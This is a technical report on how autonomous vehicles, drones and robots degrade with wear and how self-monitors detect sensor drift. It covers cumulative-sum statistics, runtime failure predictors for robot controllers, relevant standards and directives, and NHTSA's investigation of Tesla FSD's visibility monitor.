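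The published examples are also only visual. Possenti and colleagues applied the faults to Boreas, a set of recorded drives, and showed how the camera images, lidar points and radar scans changed. The examples don't measure how many more pedestrians a car would miss.

Any toolkit of this kind is also limited because recorded data do not respond to the car's actions. If a worn sensor makes a car brake late, the next camera image should show the obstacle closer, but the recording does not change. Engineers need a simulator or a test track to see the consequences. The toolkit also leaves out ultrasonic sensors, which many cars use for parking. It covers only sensors that observe the surroundings, so a worn brake or steering joint needs a different test.

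### What current rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing before a weapon enters service, whichever purchasing route the programme takes. After the initial operational tests, the services must collect data as directed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and test any further changes to the system, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. They must also watch for changes to the design or operating environment that call for new tests.

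The directive's 2023 text does not explicitly require testing a weapon with worn parts or overdue maintenance. A new software version is clearly a change to the system, but it is unclear whether a camera that has slowly slipped in its mount counts as one. Some clauses could cover wear. The directive defines failure to include "degradation or loss of intended functionality", and before fielding, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in data inputs that could contribute to failures. A drifting sensor changes those inputs, but a programme manager could reasonably read the monitoring clause as referring only to new terrain or new kinds of target.

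The directive also relies heavily on DOT&E to set standards for collecting data after fielding and for testing later changes, but that office now has far fewer staff. The directive doesn't cover unarmed systems, so it wouldn't apply to a tanker drone such as the MQ-25 if it carried no weapons.

A revision may already have changed these rules. In mid-2026, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, but the deadline must have passed by late October. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says the Pentagon has to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

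The two main international safety standards for road vehicles divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as built but perform too poorly for the situation, such as a camera in thick fog. Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262, and environmental faults under ISO 21448.

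Wear can involve both standards at once. A lightly scratched camera may work well in ordinary daylight, and a new camera may cope with a low sun, but a scratched camera facing a low sun may miss a cyclist. Engineers who analyse malfunctions and difficult conditions separately could overlook that combination. ISO 26262 also covers service and repair, and ISO 21448 covers monitoring in the field. But both mainly govern how a maker carries out its safety work, and neither sets a driving test for a ten-year-old car.

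UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for developers to provide a documented safety argument that covers maintenance. UN Regulation 157 is more specific about wear. It covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver's supervision and sets minimum distances at which their sensors must detect other vehicles. The maker has to provide evidence that wear and ageing won't reduce the sensors' performance below those minimums during the vehicle's lifetime. The regulation doesn't specify an ageing test, so the strength of the evidence depends on the maker's methods and on how closely the approval authority examines them.

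Federal safety standards in the United States apply to a vehicle up to its first sale. A car that meets them when new doesn't have to pass the same tests again ten years later, and each state decides whether to inspect older cars.

### Testing to a declared limit

An obvious objection is that nobody can test every worn state. If each of ten parts has four levels of wear, there are about a million combinations, and running 300 trials for each would take more than 300 million trials. Even those trials would miss wear between the four levels and forms of wear that no one has anticipated.

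Engineers can avoid most of this work by setting a limit on acceptable wear and testing machines at that limit. For example, British drivers have to replace car tyres before the tread falls below 1.6 millimetres, so a manufacturer can test a car's braking at that depth without testing every depth above it.

The same approach could work for a sensor. The car in the earlier braking example needs about 79 metres to stop from 67 mph. If its sensor detects a stopped car at 100 metres when new, the maker might declare 85 metres the minimum acceptable range. A lidar would reach that limit when its signal fell to 0.85², or 72%, of its original strength, and a radar when its signal fell to 0.85⁴, or 52%.

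The test team could then fit a filter that weakens the signal by the right amount and run the braking trials. If the car passed all 300 trials, the failure rate at the limit would probably be below 1%. It should be lower for cars with less wear.

That last step assumes that performance gets steadily worse as wear increases, which wasn't always the case in the Virginia Tech track tests. Engineers should therefore test a few intermediate levels too. They should also test slightly beyond the limit, because technicians can't measure wear perfectly and a learned controller may fail suddenly outside its training range.

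Some trials need every important part at its wear limit at the same time, because a car may brake reliably with either its camera or its radar at the limit but not with both. If the car fails those trials, the maker can tighten the individual limits or set a combined one.

A declared limit can't cover damage that nobody has thought of, and it protects people only if someone can check it in service. A half-degree limit on a camera's angle is of little use if a garage can measure the angle only to the nearest degree. The operator also has to obey the limit when it is inconvenient. In the invented fleet, grounding the badly worn drones would more than halve the failure rate but take a tenth of the drones out of service. An operator who is short of parts may be tempted to relax the limit without repeating the trials.

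## How can a system detect that its own hardware has drifted?

Between workshop visits, a self-monitor has to detect when a machine has passed its wear limit. A drifting sensor's readings look normal on their own, so the monitor has to compare them with a fixed limit, a physical model, another sensor, a known reference, the rest of the fleet, or the software's training data.

### Fixed limits

The simplest monitor checks that each reading falls within a fixed range. If a delivery drone's barometer reports a height of 40 kilometres, the barometer is broken. Similar rules catch readings that stop arriving, freeze at one value, or jump further than the drone could have flown.

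Fixed limits miss most drift because they have to allow every value that a healthy sensor might report. If a drone can fly at any height up to 120 metres, its limits will accept a reading of 56 metres when its true height is 50.

Limits work better on quantities that should hardly change. For example, an autopilot that continuously estimates its gyroscope's bias can also check that estimate against a limit. If the bias was 0.1 degrees per second at the factory and the software now subtracts 0.8, the gyroscope has changed a great deal, even though the corrected readings are still accurate.

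### Physical models

A monitor can use a physical model to predict a reading from other data, then check the residual, which is the difference between the actual and predicted readings. For example, a model might use a drone's weight and the air density to predict that the drone will draw 15.0 amperes in a hover. If the drone actually draws 15.8 amperes, a worn propeller could account for the difference.

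Comparing sensor readings with a model's predictions catches gradual changes that stay well within any fixed limit. It misses wear that doesn't affect the modelled quantity, and something the model leaves out, such as a parcel that is heavier than its label states, can look like wear. The model's inputs also come from sensors, so an error in one of those sensors can make a healthy part look worn.

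Other models predict the wear itself. Chin and colleagues propose separately scoring the health of a machine's power, sensing, memory and computing from one (fully healthy) to zero (failed). Software would keep updating these scores using models of how each part ages. This could reveal wear that is still too slight to measure, but a model of typical ageing won't account for damage from one drone's hard landing. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of such models varies with the conditions of use, and that running them takes computing capacity, which may itself be declining.

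### When is a residual large enough to matter?

Noise produces residuals even in healthy hardware, so the monitor needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The first step is to divide the residual *r* by its expected spread *σ*, the standard deviation of residuals on healthy hardware:

*z* = *r*/*σ*.

If the hover current of healthy drones typically differs from the prediction by 0.5 amperes, the drone above has a *z* of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. When the residual is the difference between two sensors with independent errors, its expected spread is √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²).

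A single threshold raises an alarm whenever the standardised residual *z* is above 3 or below −3. With normally distributed noise, healthy hardware triggers a false alarm about once in 370 samples. If wear raises the average residual by one standard deviation, each sample has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the threshold, so the alarm takes about 44 samples on average. The rule is slow because it tests each sample separately, so a run of slightly high values does not count towards an alarm.

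A cumulative sum adds up that evidence. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954. After each sample, the monitor computes

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *z* − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 pulls the sum down while the hardware is healthy. Stopping it at zero prevents months of good readings from building up a negative total that a fault would first have to cancel. A second sum, with the sign of *z* reversed, catches changes in the other direction.

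The table gives the average number of samples before an alarm. It comes from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control.

| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Single threshold | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single threshold, with slightly fewer false alarms. The single threshold is faster for shifts above about 2.5 standard deviations, according to JMP's *Using ARL to determine the performance of a control chart*. Engineers often run both, using the cumulative sum to catch slow wear and the single threshold to catch sudden damage.

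The same textbook chapter works through a run of 15 simulated measurements. The average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations from the eighth measurement onwards. These are the values around the change, rounded to two decimals:

| Sample | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

At sample 8, for example, *S* is 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. The alarm comes at sample 12, the fifth after the change. The single threshold never raises an alarm because no *z* in the run reaches 3; the highest is 2.14, at sample 4, before the change.

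The sum also gives a rough date for the start of the problem. In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) puts it at the sample after *S* was last zero. In this run that rule gives sample 2, six samples too early, because a few slightly high values had kept the sum just above zero. Technicians looking for a cause, such as a particular repair, should therefore check both before and after this date.

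### Choosing the limit and the samples

If a monitor takes ten samples a second, a rule that gives one false alarm in 465 samples is useless because it gives one about every 47 seconds. One remedy is to average the residual over each flight and test that average once. Another is to raise the limit. By an approximation that Bourazas gives, raising the limit from 5 to 8 increases the average time between false alarms from about 465 samples to 9,600, while the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation increases only from about 10 samples to 16.

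The monitor can be made more sensitive just after a repair, when a new error is more likely. Starting the sum at 2.5 instead of zero reduces the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 samples to 6.4. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 samples to 430.

All these figures assume that the samples are independent, but samples from a moving machine often aren't. A gust that lasts two seconds affects 20 consecutive readings at ten readings a second, and the cumulative sum treats them as 20 independent pieces of evidence. In Bourazas's example, a cumulative sum designed to give a false alarm every 200 samples gives one every 38 when the correlation between neighbouring samples is 0.5.

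The usual remedy for correlated samples is to predict each sample from the previous ones and test only the prediction error. This restores the intended false-alarm rate but makes a lasting change harder to detect, because the predictions soon include part of it. If successive samples have a correlation of 0.5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the samples soon becomes a shift of only about 0.58 standard deviations in the prediction error.

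Wear also tends to grow slowly, whereas the table's figures are for a sudden shift. If a residual grows by a hundredth of a standard deviation per flight, it takes 50 flights to reach the 0.5 that the monitor subtracts each time. Without noise, the alarm would come after 82 flights in total. Noise would usually make it come somewhat sooner, but the delay is still long for a drone that makes only one or two flights a day.

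### Comparing sensors with each other

A system can detect drift without a model by comparing sensors that measure the same quantity. If one barometer reports 50 metres and another reports 56, at least one is wrong, but the two readings don't show which. If only one has drifted, a third barometer reading of 50.3 metres identifies the faulty one as the barometer reporting 56. The software can then use the middle value, 50.3, to limit the effect of one bad sensor.

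Voting fails if two of the three sensors drift together, because they outvote the healthy one. Suppose each sensor has a 5% chance of drifting within a year. If they drift independently, the chance that two or more do so is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that heat shifts all three the same way. This common-cause degradation is then the larger risk, and voting can't detect it. Using five sensors lowers the chance that a majority drifts independently to about 0.1%, but it doesn't reduce the 1% risk from heat.

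Adding a different kind of sensor helps a system detect drift more than adding a copy of one it already has. A barometer, a satellite receiver and a downward-facing lidar all measure height, and heat is unlikely to shift all three by the same amount. Chin and colleagues recommend monitoring the whole machine for parts that decline together, because heat can age the battery and the processor at the same time, and salt can damage a sensor along with the circuits around it. Several small declines could then reveal a harsh environment before any single part reaches its limit.

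A camera and a lidar measure different quantities, but both detect the outline of a parked car. If the outlines don't line up, one of the sensors has probably moved. Correcting the error on the road usually means estimating at least 12 numbers that describe the relative angle and position of each pair of sensors. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) proposes an easier task, in which a neural network judges only whether the pair is still calibrated. This suits a continuous check, but the car needs another method to correct the error.

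*RLCNet* (2025) describes a network that estimates how to correct the alignment between a lidar, a radar and a camera. It takes a weighted average of recent estimates, so that one bad estimate has little effect but gradual drift still shows. The method assumes that the sensors' clocks agree and that each sensor's internal calibration is correct. A drifting clock or a shifted lens could therefore produce the same apparent misalignment as a bent mounting bracket. Like other methods that compare sensors with one another, it would also miss a bend in a bracket that carries all of them.

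### Known references

A known reference can reveal drift that every sensor shares. When a drone sits on its pad, its gyroscopes should read almost zero, its accelerometers should measure one gravity, and its barometer should give the pad's surveyed height after correction for the day's air pressure. Argo analysts do the same when they compare float readings with measurements from research ships.

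A check against a known reference can detect only errors that appear under the conditions of the check. A gyroscope whose readings are all 1% too low still reads zero at rest, but it underestimates a 90-degree turn by 0.9 degrees, so detecting the error requires a turn of known size. Drift can also begin just after a check and go unnoticed until the next one. The reference itself may be wrong, for example if a forklift has nudged a pad used as the reference.

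The interval between checks should depend on how fast the sensor drifts. If the fastest-drifting gyroscopes in a fleet change by 0.02 degrees per second each month and the software can tolerate an error of 0.1, the interval can't exceed five months. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) describes sensor drift as non-linear and unpredictable, so in practice the interval should be shorter. The paper models how the response of each sensor in a connected network changes over time. It uses this model to correct readings and to schedule calibrations, so sensors that drift at different rates can follow different timetables.

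### The rest of the fleet

An operator with many identical machines can compare each one with the others. Suppose 50 warehouse robots drive along the same 200-metre aisle and estimate its length from their wheel turns. Most estimates fall within half a metre of 200, but one robot estimates 202 metres. Its wheels have probably worn by about 1%.

Comparing a robot with the rest of its fleet needs no model of the robot, and it removes the effect of anything that all the robots experience, such as a newly polished floor. The comparison works best with the median, the middle value of the fleet, because a few badly worn robots can shift the average.

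If all 50 robots wear at the same rate, they all measure the aisle as 202 metres long and none stands out. Comparing that figure with the aisle's surveyed length would reveal the problem, as would comparing it with the fleet's records from its first month. If the robots differ in age, the operator can also plot each robot's estimate against the distance it has driven, and shared wear will show up as a slope. Grouping the robots by production batch can reveal a manufacturing defect, as it did when Argo's analysts grouped salinity sensors by serial number.

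A machine can also differ from the rest of its fleet because it does different work. A robot that always carries heavy loads compresses its tyres more, so its wheels turn more times over the same distance, even when they are new. False alarms also increase with the number of machines an operator compares. With a threshold of three standard deviations, 1,000 healthy robots produce about three false alarms in each round of checks.

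### Baselines that follow the drift

Many monitors keep updating their idea of normal, because a drone's hover current changes with the season and a robot's with the condition of the floor. An updating baseline can absorb slow wear in the same way. Suppose that after each flight, a monitor moves its baseline 5% of the way towards the latest reading, and that the sensor drifts by 0.01 standard deviations per flight. The gap between reading and baseline then settles at

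0.01/0.05 = 0.2 standard deviations.

The cumulative sum subtracts 0.5 each time, so a gap of 0.2 rarely builds up to an alarm. After 500 flights, the gap is still 0.2, even though the sensor is off by five standard deviations.

A slower baseline makes the drift easier to detect. If the baseline moves only 0.5% of the way toward the latest value each time, the gap between them eventually reaches two standard deviations, which the cumulative sum detects quickly. But a slow baseline takes longer to adjust to winter, so it causes more false alarms. It is safer to let the baseline move and separately record how far it has moved since the machine was in its tested configuration. The monitor can then apply a fixed limit to that total, as with the gyroscope's bias.

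### Drift or interference?

An attacker can mislead a machine by imitating slow drift. For example, fake satellite signals might shift a drone's apparent height by a centimetre a second. If the autopilot uses satellite height as a reference for the barometer, as PX4 does, it could treat the growing difference as barometer drift and wrongly adjust a healthy sensor's readings. Conversely, an operator who attributes a worn receiver's errors to an attack may ground the wrong drones and leave the receiver in place.

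Wright lists several clues that help distinguish natural degradation from an attack on a ship's sensors. One is timing, including whether the problem began suddenly and whether the sensor later recovered. Another is the frequency content of the signal, because a substance in front of a camera may filter out particular colours of light. Comparing different kinds of sensor can also help, as can inspecting the instructions that control the sensor. Malware that gradually disables a camera's pixels would look like ageing in the image, but it might leave traces in those instructions.

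Wright's experiments mostly involved sudden effects. Splashing water on a weather station produced maximum wind readings on a calm day. Interference with a ship's heading sensor made the radar picture jitter wildly, and low-power lasers cast false shadows in lidar data. Wright describes the detection as highly reliable but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. A slow attack designed to look like wear would be a harder test.

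Location can also help distinguish hardware drift from interference. If ten drones report the same shift in their satellite navigation position as they pass a particular harbour, interference is much more likely than ten identical hardware faults. If one drone has the error wherever it flies, its own hardware is the more likely cause, although an attacker who targets a single drone could produce the same pattern.

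### Comparing the present with the training data

Researchers have built monitors that check a learned robot controller's inputs, internal activity and planned movements for signs of trouble. Most are meant to predict that a task is about to fail, whatever the cause, so a bent camera mount or an unfamiliar cup could trigger the same alarm.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that combines two signals. One signal measures how unfamiliar the camera images are by comparing the outputs of two neural networks. The first network has fixed, random settings, and the second learns to reproduce the first's output on images from successful runs. A larger difference between their outputs on a new image indicates that the image is less familiar.

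The second signal measures how uncertain the controller is about its next movement. FIPER has the controller generate many possible movements and computes their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Entropy is high if the movements point in all directions, but fairly low if half pass an obstacle closely on the left and half on the right, because both plans are clear. FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals stay high over a short period.

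Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, including stacking blocks in simulation and folding a real rope into a pretzel shape. They set the thresholds from 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. Some test runs had altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
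| Both signals high | Varies during the run | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals high | Varies, with a false-alarm guarantee | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals high | Constant, with a false-alarm guarantee | 59% | 13% |
| Either signal high | Constant | 93% | 57% |

The guaranteed false-alarm rates were between 1% and 10%, depending on the setting, but the guarantee covers only runs like those used to set the thresholds. The altered conditions probably explain much of the excess false alarms. The results may also be slightly too favourable, because the researchers chose the threshold type and period length that scored best on these same tasks.

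Whether such a monitor is useful depends on how often the robot fails. If a share *p* of runs fail, the monitor catches a share *d* of failures, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of successes, then the probability that an alarm is genuine is

*pd*/[*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

FIPER's most sensitive rule for two signals raises an alarm in 91% of failed runs (*d* = 0.91) and 35% of successful ones (*f* = 0.35). If half of all runs fail, 72% of alarms are genuine. If only 5% fail, which is more typical of a robot in commercial use, 12% are genuine.

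### Guarantees on missed failures as well as false alarms

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) set limits on both false alarms and missed failures. A limit on false alarms alone doesn't ensure that a monitor catches many failures. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, is a small network that reads the internal activity of the robot's controller. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the failure became apparent, so that it would learn the warning signs and not the aftermath. The monitor also predicts the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp.

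Before use, the software searches for a threshold that meets both targets with 90% confidence. If it finds none, it reports that it can't give the guarantee. This happened in four to seven of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the targets. In all the others, the threshold met both targets on new runs of familiar tasks.

The guarantees held much less often on tasks the monitor had not seen before. There, it met its false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of the experiments that produced a threshold, and its detection target in 57% to 90%. Existing methods did far worse, meeting their false-alarm targets in at most 21% of experiments.

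On a real robot, VLA-TuG's warnings for unseen tasks were barely better than chance. Podolinsky and colleagues scored early detection out of 100, averaged over false-alarm rates of up to 40%. VLA-TuG scored 25.8 on unseen tasks and 47.6 on seen tasks, while flagging runs at random would score about 20.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness by adding altered runs, such as runs with extra objects on the table or reworded instructions, to the data that train the monitor and set its thresholds. On a real arm running the controller π0, this raised the monitor's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a monitor catches more failures and raises fewer false alarms. But π0 failed so often that a monitor which flagged every run would have scored 0.73. With a second controller, SAFECAST scored 0.81, compared with 0.77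 for flagging every run.

Detection rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers count detections differently. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early only if it comes by the time the failure becomes apparent. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) counts a failure as detected only if the score is above the threshold at or after the start of the failure, and reports earlier alarms separately. An alarm well before the failure might therefore count under the first definition but not the second. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers inspected each run frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong. This makes delays measurable, although people may disagree about the exact frame.

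The surgical study also illustrates how these guarantees work. It set the threshold at the highest warning score recorded across 19 successful runs. If the next successful run takes place in the same conditions, its peak score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. Wear breaks the assumption that conditions stay the same. A robot with loose joints may still complete its task, but with unusual movements that push the score over the threshold. The alarm would be false as a warning about the task, but it would correctly indicate that the robot has changed.

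### Separating harmful change from harmless change

Detectors of unfamiliar data often raise alarms about harmless changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines four datasets, on topics such as bank marketing and hospital readmission, in which the data changed but the software's accuracy hardly fell. Five standard detectors scored at least 0.9 at distinguishing the new data from the old, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These datasets are tables of records, but a detector could raise a similar alarm about camera images after the owner replaces a yellowed cover with a clear one.

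A more useful monitor would raise an alarm only when errors become more common. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) introduced a test that does this continuously while controlling the rate of false alarms. The test requires checking at least some of the software's predictions against the correct answers. A delivery company could do this by measuring where its drones land, but the operator of a driverless car rarely has the true distance to every cyclist the car passes.

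*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model to estimate the main model's errors, so it doesn't need the true outcomes. Any quantity that rises and falls with the error could be used in place of that estimate. But the second model may have been trained only on data from hardware in good condition. If a camera then slips in its mount, the second model's estimates could be as unreliable as the main model's predictions.

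*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests without true outcomes rest on assumptions that are hard to check and usually need many samples. Its method uses a few true outcomes to correct a large number of estimated ones. Suppose a model estimates from flight data that 6% of 1,000 landings missed the pad. Staff then measure 50 other landings and find that 10% missed, where the model estimated 4%. The model was six percentage points too low on those 50, so the corrected estimate for the fleet is 12%. The monitor raises an alarm when the error rate exceeds an agreed tolerance by more than chance would explain. The researchers tested the method on image recognition, language models and telecommunications.

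*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring as a series of bets that something has changed. For each new case, the software calculates what share of earlier cases had larger errors. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and betting on low values earns nothing on average. If errors have grown, low values become common and the winnings accumulate. For example, suppose each bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 minus the share. A share of 0.1 then multiplies the stake by 1.4, and fourteen such results in a row turn one unit into 111.

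If the monitor raises an alarm when the stake has grown 100-fold, the probability that it ever gives a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs. A cumulative sum, by contrast, will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

WATCH also adapts to mild changes in the inputs, so it doesn't raise an alarm for every new neighbourhood or season. It should still react when a sensor drifts, because the same input then means something different. But it needs true outcomes to detect this, and it might treat a very slow drift as a series of mild changes. An operator could guard against that by keeping some of the original data as a fixed comparison.

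### Tests on worn hardware

The tests of FIPER, VLA-TuG and SAFECAST used new tasks, unfamiliar objects and rearranged scenes, not worn joints or old cameras, so their detection rates can't be applied directly to wear. As a robot's gears loosen over a year, its arm may miss by a little more each month without its camera images ever looking unfamiliar or its planned movements becoming more uncertain.

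Artificial ageing is the nearest thing to a test on worn sensors. *VALISENS* (2025), a project on sensors for automated driving, put cameras through repeated heating and cooling under LV 124, a car-industry test standard, and found no significant loss of sharpness or calibration in these initial experiments. The project therefore designed its monitor to look for dirt, ice, fogging and defects in the image sensor instead. These problems affect object detection. A standard detector's score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened.

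The result is reassuring about heat and cold, but it provides little evidence about grit, scratches or a bracket that slips after a collision, because thermal cycling doesn't cause them. A monitor trained to recognise mud may not detect that a clean, focused camera is misaligned by half a degree.

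## How well do self-monitors work in service?

Manufacturers rarely publish how often their self-monitors miss a problem or raise a false alarm in daily use. The fullest public account concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates, but which the driver must supervise and remains responsible for. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating FSD's monitor since October 2024.

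Glare, fog and airborne dust, not wear, impaired the cameras in these crashes. The case is still relevant to wear because a monitor for scratched lenses would also need to detect that the car's perception has become unreliable and warn the driver in time. Fog is in one respect easier to detect than a slowly yellowing cover, because it changes the whole image within seconds, but the car may also have only seconds to respond.

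### Tesla's move to cameras alone

In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar from its cars and rely entirely on cameras. It developed a degradation detection system to go with the change, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is meant to alert the driver when conditions have impaired the cameras.

Dropping radar made such a monitor more necessary and probably harder to build, because the software can no longer check the cameras against a different kind of sensor. It has to assess each camera's images alone or compare them with images from other cameras, which the same fog may also obscure.

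### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened an investigation after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of poor visibility. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. The agency first asked whether FSD reacted appropriately to such conditions. By March 2026 it had narrowed the alleged defect to the monitor's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

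On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation now covers an estimated 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million.

By the end of the investigation's first stage, the count had risen to nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that stage, states that in the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect the impaired visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further similar crashes, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the driving software and the monitor both failed in the same crash.

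The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed the required report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even those three might still have happened, because an earlier alert doesn't guarantee that the driver would have braked in time.

NHTSA is concerned about the updated monitor as well as the original, according to the document that opened the engineering analysis. In March, the agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It is also examining six more recent incidents, which may be unrelated.

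Investigators can't calculate the monitor's failure rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars without knowing how often cars using FSD drove into fog or glare and how often the monitor warned in time. The crashes show that the monitor can fail in common conditions, but it could be failing in one case in ten or one in ten thousand.

### Tesla's position

Most of Tesla's detailed response is confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that publication would help competitors improve their technology and investigative methods, and that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asks for the same protection for a presentation on how its cameras work in low visibility. A third response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*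 (2025).

Tesla says publicly that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. On an earnings call in April 2025, it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture, where strong light can wash out detail. If so, and if it works as claimed, drivers would need fewer warnings about glare. Thick fog and dust are a different problem because they scatter light before it reaches the camera.

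Tesla has also advertised FSD in broader terms. When someone posted that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe this are less likely to take over as visibility falls, so they depend more on the monitor.

### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 questions for Tesla. One of them divides the system's response to poor visibility into separate intervals:

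- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides to keep driving or hand over;
- from the first detection until the driver receives an alert;
- from the alert until FSD disengages.

A self-monitor can be slow to recognise a problem, or slow to alert the driver after recognising it. If recognition is slow, engineers need a better detector. If only the alert is late, they may have set its threshold high to avoid bothering drivers, and could lower it. It also matters which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

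In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla tested how this affected drivers' ability to respond. It has also asked for counts of correct and false detections by two versions of the monitor. Finally, it asks about any changes since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. Tesla has to describe any trade-off for each change, such as more missed cases.

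Needless braking is a nuisance, but NHTSA has treated it as the lesser danger in at least one case. On the day it sent these questions, it closed a separate investigation into unexpected deceleration, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those on individual crashes and the trade-offs of reducing false detections. Answers about warning times, the changed alert, and detection counts were still due in August. By 5 December 2026, no answers had appeared publicly, the investigation was still open, and neither NHTSA nor Tesla had announced a recall over the alleged defect.

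### How incomplete crash records hide misses

NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance, often within one or five days of learning about them. In August 2025, it opened an audit of Tesla because many of the company's reports had arrived several months or more after the crash (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

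In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA's auditors ask about problems that can cause a crash to be missed: outages in the software that searches crash data, communication faults in the cars, and older data that Tesla had not finished reviewing. Their list of possibly late reports includes at least one of the nine visibility crashes. Tesla also told the visibility investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

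Outsiders have even less information. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much the public can learn about such crashes from partly redacted federal records.

Missed warnings are harder to count than warnings given, because a warning can leave an entry in the car's log, but a miss leaves no record unless something else goes wrong. Suppose a fleet meets blinding glare 1,000 times, and the monitor warns the driver in 900 cases and misses 100. In most of the missed cases, the road is clear or the driver brakes anyway. Five end in a crash, and the manufacturer learns of four. An analyst who has only the warning logs and crash reports would count 900 detections and four misses, and calculate a detection rate of 99.6% when the true rate is 90%.

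Wear would be even harder to find in such records. Glare or fog may be visible in a car's video or mentioned by a witness. If a camera had slipped half a degree before a crash, investigators would have to measure its angle afterwards, and the impact might have bent the mount. The crash could easily be recorded as driver inattention.

To find degradation that a monitor misses, an operator has to check for it independently. The operator can inspect a random sample of machines that raised no alarm, or fit degraded sensors to a few machines and count how many of those sensors the monitor flags.

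### False alarms on military aircraft

For decades, military aircraft have carried built-in tests that check their equipment. The record of these tests is a useful guide to false alarms, although technicians can check a crewed jet's fault codes after every flight.

The F-35's self-monitoring performed poorly at first. It was required to average at least 50 flight hours between false alarms, but DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2014 put the actual figure at less than one hour. At that rate, a two-hour flight would produce more than two false alarms on average, while the requirement allowed one in every 25 such flights. The diagnostic software was immature and has changed since, so these figures don't describe today's jets.

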